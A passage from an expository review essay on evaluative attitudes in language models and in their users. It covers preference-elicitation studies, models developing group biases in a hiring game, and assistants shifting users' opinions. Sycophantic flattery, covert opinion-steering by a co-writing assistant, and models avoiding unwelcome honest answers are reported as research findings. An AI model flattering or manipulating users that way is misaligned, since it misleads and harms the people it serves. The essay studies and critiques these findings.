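The attitude has not changed, because a prompt does not alter a model's weights, and the original sentence gets almost the same result when the researcher runs it again. Changing the order of the labels shifts the result by about five points, so the test's format could explain only a small part of the drop to 52. The third reading fits best, because "BLM" refers to the same organisation and does not change the answer, but "the movement" could be almost any movement, and a sentence attacking an unknown movement has no clear political side.

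The researcher could check this by asking the model which movement the sentence was about. If it answered "Black Lives Matter" and still chose "centre", the object would apparently be the same, and the more likely explanation would be that the name itself makes the label "right" more probable.

Maab and colleagues replaced names in sentences with pronouns or vague descriptions. This changed the political label that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to 24.7 per cent of sentences, but changed the bias label for only 4.4 per cent. They conclude that judgments of bias are fairly stable and judgments of political side are fragile.

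The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. The reported accuracy figures imply that the model labelled about 92 per cent of the original sentences biased, when only about half were, and a model that nearly always gives the same label will rarely change it. The model also identified the political side correctly less than half the time, so many of its political labels may have been close to guesses. Maab and colleagues do not report rerunning the model on the unchanged sentences, which would have shown how often its labels change even when the text stays the same.

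Other experiments more openly change the object being evaluated. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested models on choices between ordinary and premium products. It reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. A treat and a routine purchase are arguably different objects to evaluate.

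### Parrots, kayaks and human lives

A model might answer individual questions inconsistently and still have an overall ranking of preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a ranking in 23 models. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, using a set of 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot. They swapped the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first would appear indifferent.

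They then gave each outcome x an average value, μ, and a variance, σ², chosen so that this formula fitted the model's choices as closely as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If a parrot has an average value of 1.0 and a kayak 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73 per cent. The further this probability is from 50 per cent, the stronger the preference.

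Larger models were more decisive, and the formula predicted their choices better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the quarter expected if every choice were a coin toss. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time.

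Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied a trade of about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answers to direct questions may contradict this preference.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. The lack of cycles in the models' choices is good evidence that the answers follow a single order, but many simple rules would produce one, such as always choosing the more cheerful description. It is also compatible with Schwarz's view that people construct attitudes when they need them. The results also depend on forcing the model to choose, since Khan and colleagues report that the study's high-level findings did not replicate when a model could say that it was indifferent.

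### Making an option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test of whether the choices reflect values. They took 100 outcomes from the same collection, used seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model that prefers an outcome to an alternative should still prefer that outcome when it is improved. An outcome passed the test only if the model never chose a better version of it less often than a worse one.

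| Model | Sequences passed, reasoning off | Sequences passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single stray answer can make a whole sequence fail, because each choice rate comes from 20 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the better and worse versions and GPT-5.5 helped to check them, so some failures may be disagreements about what counts as an improvement. Neither problem explains why the largest model did worse than the middle one. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that values simply become more coherent as models get larger.

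Reasoning made evaluations more stable at every model size. This suggests that the models were partly working out their evaluations when asked. In Hodges and Wilson's study of people, by contrast, thinking about reasons made many attitudes less stable.

In both studies, the model faced no consequences for its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. For the same length of output, the models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The fitted scores imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

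More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles. Several models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and the researchers had to remove this effect statistically. People who have to do the work they choose have a reason to choose carefully, but it is unclear whether this applies to models, since sorting words does not tire them.

These results contradict those of Ajayi and colleagues less directly than it seems, because a model can rank a fixed set of tasks without cycles and still respond erratically when someone slightly improves one of the options. Testing the response to small improvements is more relevant in practice, since users will rarely ask about exactly the outcomes that researchers have already ranked.

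### A prize the model prefers

If a preference is like a human motive, a model should work harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first had each model rank outcomes, such as saving people of a certain nationality or adopting a certain policy. The rankings were coherent and predicted an average of 94 per cent of held-out choices.

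Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was near the top of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Three other models compared the two entries without seeing either outcome.

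The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version in each comparison, leaving out ties. No effect would give 50 per cent.

| Comparison | First version preferred |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5% |

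The first result could easily be due to chance, and it was not reliably above 50 per cent for any combination of model and task. The other rows rule out some simple explanations. The models could write better when the prompt asked for it, the judges could detect the improvement, and the prizes affected the models' work, since harmful ones made it worse.

This is strong evidence that the rankings do not act as general incentives, but weaker evidence that they affect nothing. Research on people has found that an attitude predicts behaviour best when the two match closely, and the quality of a translation has little to do with which charity deserves money. A professional translator would presumably work equally well for either charity. Slama and colleagues (2026), whose study Zhou and Ackerman describe, found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they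 refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The preferences therefore seem to carry over to similar decisions but not much further.

### Beans nobody eats

Evaluations can also form while a person or a model is making decisions. In an experiment by Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), people played a computer game in which they chose whether to eat beans that differed in shape and speckles. Good beans gave them energy and bad ones took it away. Players corrected false positive attitudes by eating the beans, but false negative attitudes lasted longer because players avoided the beans they thought were bad and so never discovered that they were good.

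Stereotypes may arise in a similar way. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, studied how people can come to see differences between groups that do not differ. A manager who has had one good employee from a group may keep hiring from it and learn nothing about other groups.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hiring game that Bai and colleagues had used with people. The player fills 40 vacancies in an invented city. For each vacancy, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. The jobs fall into four types and include doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Every applicant has a 90 per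 cent chance of success at every job, but the player does not know this.

To measure how far each group ends up in particular types of job, the researchers calculated the entropy of its jobs:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's hires that went to each type of job. The score is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups. A group hired equally into all four types of job has an entropy of 2 and adds nothing to the score. A group hired only as janitors has an entropy of 0, and if every group were hired into only one type of job, the score would be 2.

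Random hiring scores about .25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. People scored .84. The newest models in the study averaged 1.39. Among them, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without written reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models divided the groups more than their predecessors did, even though they did better on a standard test of social bias.

The groups' names do not seem to be the main cause, since the group that got the doctors' jobs usually changed between games. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning was a partial exception, with allocations that were more alike across games. This might reflect an association with the names or their order in the prompt.

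All the groups were equally good here, so the models could repeat a successful choice, and hire unequally, without doing worse at what the prompt asked. In another version, the groups' chances of success at each type of job ranged from 75 to 90 per cent. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a type of job 26 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Doubling the rounds did not help. However, 40 hires spread evenly over four groups and four types of job leave only two or three results for each combination, so even a player who explored perfectly would have trouble telling 90 per cent from 75.

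Asking the models to be fair reduced the division somewhat. A bonus for hiring from different groups reduced it much more, to below the level of random hiring for nearly all the models. Because the bonus directly rewarded variety, this result shows how well the models follow an objective, and they may still have associated groups with jobs.

In a version about resettling refugees, adding the applicants' age and education lowered the score by .70 on average, and adding their hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by .42. Age and education gave the models other plausible explanations for a success or failure, so they relied less on the group.

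An evaluation formed in one game disappears when the next begins, because the model's weights have not changed. An AI agent that kept notes on its past decisions would retain the evaluation longer, and could keep avoiding a group it had little experience with, just as the players avoided good beans.

### After writing an essay

People's attitudes sometimes shift toward a position they have just defended in writing, especially if they felt free to choose it. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's opinion. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, including Mahzarin Banaji, tested GPT-4o for the same pattern. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. Its evaluation moved toward the essay's position, and moved more when the prompt appeared to let it choose which essay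 to write.

The model's behaviour closely resembles people's, but dissonance is not needed to explain it. The essay could affect the evaluation only as part of the text the model was continuing, and a favourable rating is a more likely continuation after a page of praise for Putin.

The effect of choice is harder, but still possible, to explain this way. An essay someone chose to write is better evidence of their opinion than one a teacher assigned. Human readers know this, and a model trained on human writing could reflect it. People may also judge their own opinions by this kind of evidence, which would fit Fazio's finding that people's attitudes are more accessible when they infer them from something they chose to do.

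A psychologist could find out whether a person's change in attitude lasted by asking again a week later. GPT-4o would have no record of the essay in a new conversation, so its evaluation should return to where it started. The experiment changed the model's answer in one context, but its weights would still tend to produce the old evaluation in any other.

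## Measuring the attitudes of users, 2015-2026

A person, unlike GPT-4o, can carry a changed attitude from one conversation into the next. Researchers have studied people's attitudes toward AI and whether using it changes their attitudes toward other things. Most of these studies use questionnaires or look at the decisions people make. The few that use implicit measures have found that people associate good things more readily with humans than with AI, but these measures have had mixed success in predicting who will follow an AI's advice.

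### Humans against machines

Questionnaires about AI usually measure attitudes directly, so respondents can easily tell what is being measured. In the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, people rate 20 statements, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", from 1 to 5. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, where participants judged whether faces were real or synthetic, answers were consistent within the scale's positive and negative subscales, with internal consistencies of .91 and .85.

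Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, compared answers to a direct question with scores on an IAT. They recruited 1,139 people online around New Year 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, and analysed data from the 829 who remained after exclusions. In the IAT, participants used the same keys to sort good and bad words and pictures of humans and AI doing the same jobs, such as a delivery boy and a pizza drone, or a soldier and a war drone. About 77 per cent of participants had scores that favoured humans, while 70 per cent gave a positive opinion of AI when asked directly.

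The table shows how the two results combined. Fietta and colleagues report six of the nine counts, and the other three can be calculated from their percentages.

| Stated opinion of AI | IAT favours AI | No clear preference | IAT favours humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 107 | 439 |
| Neutral | 10 | 26 | 158 |
| Negative | 3 | 6 | 42 |

The two measures agreed for only 106 people, or 13 per cent. Chance alone would produce the same figure, given the row and column totals. If the categories are scored as −1, 0 and 1, the correlation is about .06. People who said they disliked AI were only slightly more likely to favour humans on the IAT than people who said they liked AI.

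Fietta and colleagues attribute the gap to "unconscious and innate biases", but their experiment tested neither awareness nor innateness. A simpler explanation is that the question was about AI alone, whereas the IAT compared AI with people, and a participant could like AI and still prefer people. Every picture also showed AI doing a job that a person could do, which may have reminded participants of unemployment. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The IAT did measure something relevant, since the 216 participants who worked in AI were more favourable to AI on both measures.

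A single-category IAT measures associations with AI without comparing it to humans. For example, AI words share a key with words for competence in one stage and with words for incompetence in the other. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, gave these tests and direct questions to two samples of 99 and 97 people in China. On both kinds of measure, the first sample associated AI more with competence than incompetence, and more with warmth than coldness. The second associated it more with men, the young, the rich and White people than with women, the old, the poor and people who are not White.

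These results are more favourable than Fietta's, though the samples were small and were collected four years later in a different country. Competence and warmth are also narrower than a general evaluation, since someone can think a machine competent and dislike it for that reason. Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on text. Word vectors linked AI with warmth, as people did, but BERT models linked it with coldness, so text is a doubtful substitute for asking people, at least on this point.

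Attitudes to AI matter in practice if they affect whether people rely on it. IAT experiments have found that people with a stronger bias against AI rely less on an algorithm's advice at first, and that the bias matters less once they have seen how well the algorithm performs. That fits Fazio's MODE model reasonably well, because experience gives people something other than their first reaction to base their decisions on. Stated preferences can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that although people preferred the AI's advice, neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour when that behaviour carried a reward.

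### Choosing whom to interview

The largest experiment to combine an IAT with a measure of reliance on biased advice is about hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose three of five applicants to interview. Two were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. These four had similarly good work histories. The fifth was unqualified and was included to catch inattentive participants. Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant therefore had to choose more applicants from one group than the other.

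Participants first chose applicants without help. They then saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI, with different amounts of racial bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real language models and made up the extreme version. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more White applicants than other applicants.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
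|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Equal | 49% | 54% |
| White applicants about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Other applicants about three-quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only other applicants | 9% | 14% |

People followed the moderate bias almost exactly, in whichever direction it went. They might not follow it as closely in a real company. The four good applicants were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose among them. The AI also never recommended the unqualified applicant, which may have made it look trustworthy. Still, recruiters often choose between similar applicants, and a small bias in each choice could exclude many people.

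Participants also took an IAT that paired racial groups with high and low status. On average, they associated White people with high status more strongly than they did the other groups, with D scores from .26 to .47. Yet without recommendations, they had chosen White and other applicants at similar rates. Neither individual IAT scores nor stated beliefs about the groups helped predict who would follow the AI.

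That finding is less informative than the sample size suggests. After exclusions, Wilson and colleagues had 1,526 decisions, or about three per person. Three yes-or-no outcomes are a very rough measure of anyone's tendency to discriminate, and one IAT is only a moderately stable measure of an association, so the experiment could easily have missed a real link between the two. It is much better evidence that the recommendations had a large effect than that people's own associations had no effect.

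Participants who took the IAT before choosing applicants were up to 13 percentage points more likely to make choices that went against the usual stereotypes. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The test might work as a kind of bias training, but participants may also have guessed from it what the experiment was about.

Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor still followed them to a large extent, so asking people whether they relied on the AI would have been misleading. When the AI recommended no White applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants.

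### After the advice stops

People can follow a machine's recommendation without changing their attitude, because they may just trust the machine on that occasion. A better test is to see how they judge cases without the machine. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did this in three experiments with a simulated medical diagnosis. Some participants classified cases with the help of an AI that made systematic errors, and they kept making the same errors when they continued without it.

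*Warning people about the risk of AI error* explains that people could do the task well on their own, using clear visual criteria, and that the AI's mistakes were noticeable. This later study found that a warning about AI error made people less likely to acquire the bias. The warning may have given them a reason to check the AI's suggestions against what they could see.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased. They tested several kinds of judgment and several algorithms, including a popular text-to-image program. The range of tasks makes it unlikely that the effect depends on one unusual set of pictures.

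Both teams measured judgments and used no implicit measure of attitudes. Someone who learns from an AI to misclassify medical images has acquired a bad rule but may not like or dislike anything more than before. A changed social judgment is closer to an attitude, though it could still be a belief about what is typical. An evaluative priming task before and after the interaction would help show whether the person's evaluation had also changed.

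### Googling a profession

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) used an implicit measure in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They asked 450 Americans to search Google for descriptions of 22 occupations, and 423 completed the task. One group searched for images and another for text in Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

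The images people found were much more gendered than the text. A news article can mention a doctor without using "he" or "she", but a photograph of a doctor usually shows a man or a woman. People who searched for images also gave more extreme ratings. The average rating for "model", for example, was −0.62 in the image group and −0.32 in the text group. Across all occupations, the difference in strength was much smaller, at 0.06 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

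Participants then took an IAT that paired men and women with science and the liberal arts. The average D score in the image group was .11 higher than in the control group (p = .005) and .05 higher than in the text group (p = .09). This is some evidence that searching for images strengthened the association between gender and these fields, but there is little evidence that it did so more than searching for text.

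Three days later, participants took the IAT again, and the image group still scored higher than the control group. This makes it less likely that the pictures had merely helped people remember which categories shared a key. But Guilbeault and colleagues found the implicit results less stable across their two studies than the explicit ones, and call the implicit results "suggestive". The ratings and the IAT also measured stereotypes rather than attitudes, since a person can associate fashion models with women whatever their opinion of either.

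### An assistant with opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues measured something closer to an attitude in Fazio's sense. They had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society, and to the other that it was bad.

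People given an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts, whether it favoured or criticised social media. Laziness explains some of this, since the effect was larger among people who finished quickly. But the effect also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes writing, and only 11.5 per cent of participants' sentences came entirely from the assistant.

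A survey afterwards asked participants for their own view of social media. In the control group, 35 per cent said it was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted views by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small for one person, but an assistant with millions of users could noticeably move public opinion if they lasted. The experiment took about six minutes, so it cannot show whether they did.

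The assistant may have persuaded people with its arguments. It may also have changed what they wrote, and they then inferred their opinion from the post, as people sometimes do after writing an essay. Participants could reject any suggestion, so the post would have felt like their own. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have some people read the same suggestions without writing anything.

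Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes through self-report and the content of the posts, and used no implicit measure. They asked participants about their prior opinions only at the end, to avoid committing them to a position. By then the assistant had influenced the answers. People who remember their old opinion as closer to their new one may not notice that it has changed. Most participants considered the assistant's suggestions balanced and reasonable.

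An assistant can also influence users by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, examined flattering responses to people's conflicts with others. According to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, participants became less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship, while their trust in the AI and preference for it increased. The trust scale included items on whether the model was truthful and had integrity. These measures were again self-reports, and people who say they intend to apologise may not do so.

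### Two adjectives

A chatbot already has a record of what its users write, including some evaluations. In 2015 Rocklage and Fazio introduced the Evaluative Lexicon, a list of adjectives scored for what each implies about the writer's attitude. The scores are average ratings from a large group of judges. They cover valence (whether the word is positive or negative), extremity (how far it is from neutral, up to 4.5), and emotionality (how far the evaluation seems to rest on feelings about the object rather than thoughts about its qualities, from 0 to 9).

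Suppose a user writes, "This chatbot is delightful, and its summaries are smart." *Attitude accessibility as a function of emotionality*, by Rocklage and Fazio, gives scores for both adjectives.

| Adjective | Valence | Extremity | Emotionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delightful" | positive | 3.32 | 7.27 |
| "smart" | positive | 3.34 | 2.89 |
| Average | positive | 3.33 | 5.08 |

The two words are almost equally positive, but "delightful" suggests a feeling while "smart" suggests a judgment, so their average emotionality of 5.08 describes neither very well. The adjectives also apply to different objects, so it would be better to record an emotional attitude toward the chatbot and a more reasoned one toward its summaries.

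There is good evidence that the lexicon measures this difference. In one of the 2015 experiments, people read about an invented sea animal, either in a moving story about meeting it or in an encyclopedia-style description. The adjectives they chose for it predicted far better than chance which version they had read. In 5.9 million Amazon reviews, emotional adjectives appeared more often near "feel", and less emotional ones near "think" and "believe".

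Emotionality is also related to accessibility, the usual sign of a strong attitude. In three experiments, students chose adjectives to describe objects such as roller coasters and traffic lights, then pressed a key as fast as possible when each object's name appeared to show whether they were for or against it. They responded faster to objects they had described in more emotional terms, even after the researchers controlled for the extremity of the attitudes. A fourth experiment, with 97 people recruited online, put the speed test first and got the same result, so choosing the adjectives had not created the difference.

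This held mainly for positive attitudes; among negative ones, emotionality made no reliable difference to speed. Rocklage and Fazio suggest that any negative reaction is enough reason to avoid something, whereas people learn to make finer distinctions among things they like because they keep going back to them. A user who calls a chatbot delightful therefore probably has a slightly more accessible attitude than one who calls it smart, but the lexicon can't be used to make a similar comparison between two users who complain.

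Emotional words can also help predict what people decide when they have mixed feelings. In earlier research by the same authors, people who had chosen both positive and negative adjectives for an object tended to decide quickly in favour of whichever side was more emotional. A user who finds an assistant delightful but unreliable might therefore keep using it.

*From tools to thieves* (2025) estimated how warm, competent and human-like people considered AI from the metaphors they used for it, such as a tool, a robot or an assistant. It then tested whether these "implicit perceptions" helped to explain trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, after accounting for age, gender, race and use of AI. The perceptions are implicit only in the sense that nobody asked for them directly, since someone who calls AI a thief is openly expressing an opinion.

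### The people who grade the answers

Some people's attitudes can affect a model as well. In one common form of alignment training, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. It fits the scores so that they predict the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

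The developers then train the chat model to produce answers with higher scores. Suppose two equally accurate answers about a new tax differ only in whether they sound favourable to it, and every rater chooses the one she agrees with. If 60 of 100 raters support the tax, the favourable answer's score will be higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The reward model can't distinguish the raters' political opinions from judgements of quality, so training will push the chat model towards the favourable answer as if it were better.

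Several findings suggest that real ratings reflect attitudes of this kind. In Houston and Fazio's study, people's opinions on capital punishment affected their ratings of research on it. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people judged writing more harshly if they believed AI had produced it. Cheng's participants preferred the flattering AI. Participants in Jakesch's experiment accepted more suggestions from an assistant that shared their view, so a company that treated accepted suggestions as a sign of quality would reward agreement.

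None of these experiments trained a model on the ratings, so they support only the first half of the argument. The closest evidence for the second half comes from Hofmann and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, described Black people more favorably than GPT-3 did but showed no clear improvement in its treatment of their dialect. Raters may have marked down openly racist answers but not noticed, or not been shown, subtler ones. To test the whole argument, researchers could measure raters' attitudes first, train separate reward models on the choices of raters with differing attitudes, and compare the resulting chat models.

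### Scoring a single user

A company could run the Evaluative Lexicon over a user's chats and store the result as her attitude to a politician or an ethnic group, but the scores are much less suitable for judging individuals than for comparing large groups. Some people use emotional language about almost everything. Rocklage and Fazio corrected for this by subtracting each participant's average emotionality from her score for each object, which requires evaluations of many objects. Scoring adjectives from a list also does not detect sarcasm or distinguish a user's own opinions from quotations. Users may also ask a chatbot to write praise they do not believe, for example in a reference for an employee they want to leave.

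Even a fairly accurate score would often be wrong about the people it flagged. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are hostile to some group, and that a program classifies 80 per cent of the hostile users and 80 per cent of the others correctly. It would flag 80 hostile users and 180 who are not hostile, so more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. An IAT would not solve this, because people's scores change too much between sittings.

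The experiments had safeguards that ordinary chatbot use lacks. Fietta's participants gave informed consent and remained anonymous. Wilson's participants signed a consent form but were told only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time, and the researchers explained its real purpose afterwards. Before publishing their data, Jakesch and colleagues had an assistant remove records that might be private.

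When someone asks a chatbot for help with a letter, her permission to store the letter should not count as permission to infer her politics from it. To consent to that, she would need to know what the company wants to infer, who will see the result and what they may do with it, and she should be able to refuse without losing the service. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, and explicit consent is one of the limited grounds for processing them.

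Asking for consent may change what people write, as participants in Fazio's 1995 research changed their questionnaire answers to suit the experimenter. Researchers can sometimes justify hiding a study's purpose until the end, because an ethics committee has approved the study and the score has no consequences for the participant. A company that secretly used a score to decide what a user sees or pays could not remedy this by explaining it to her afterwards.
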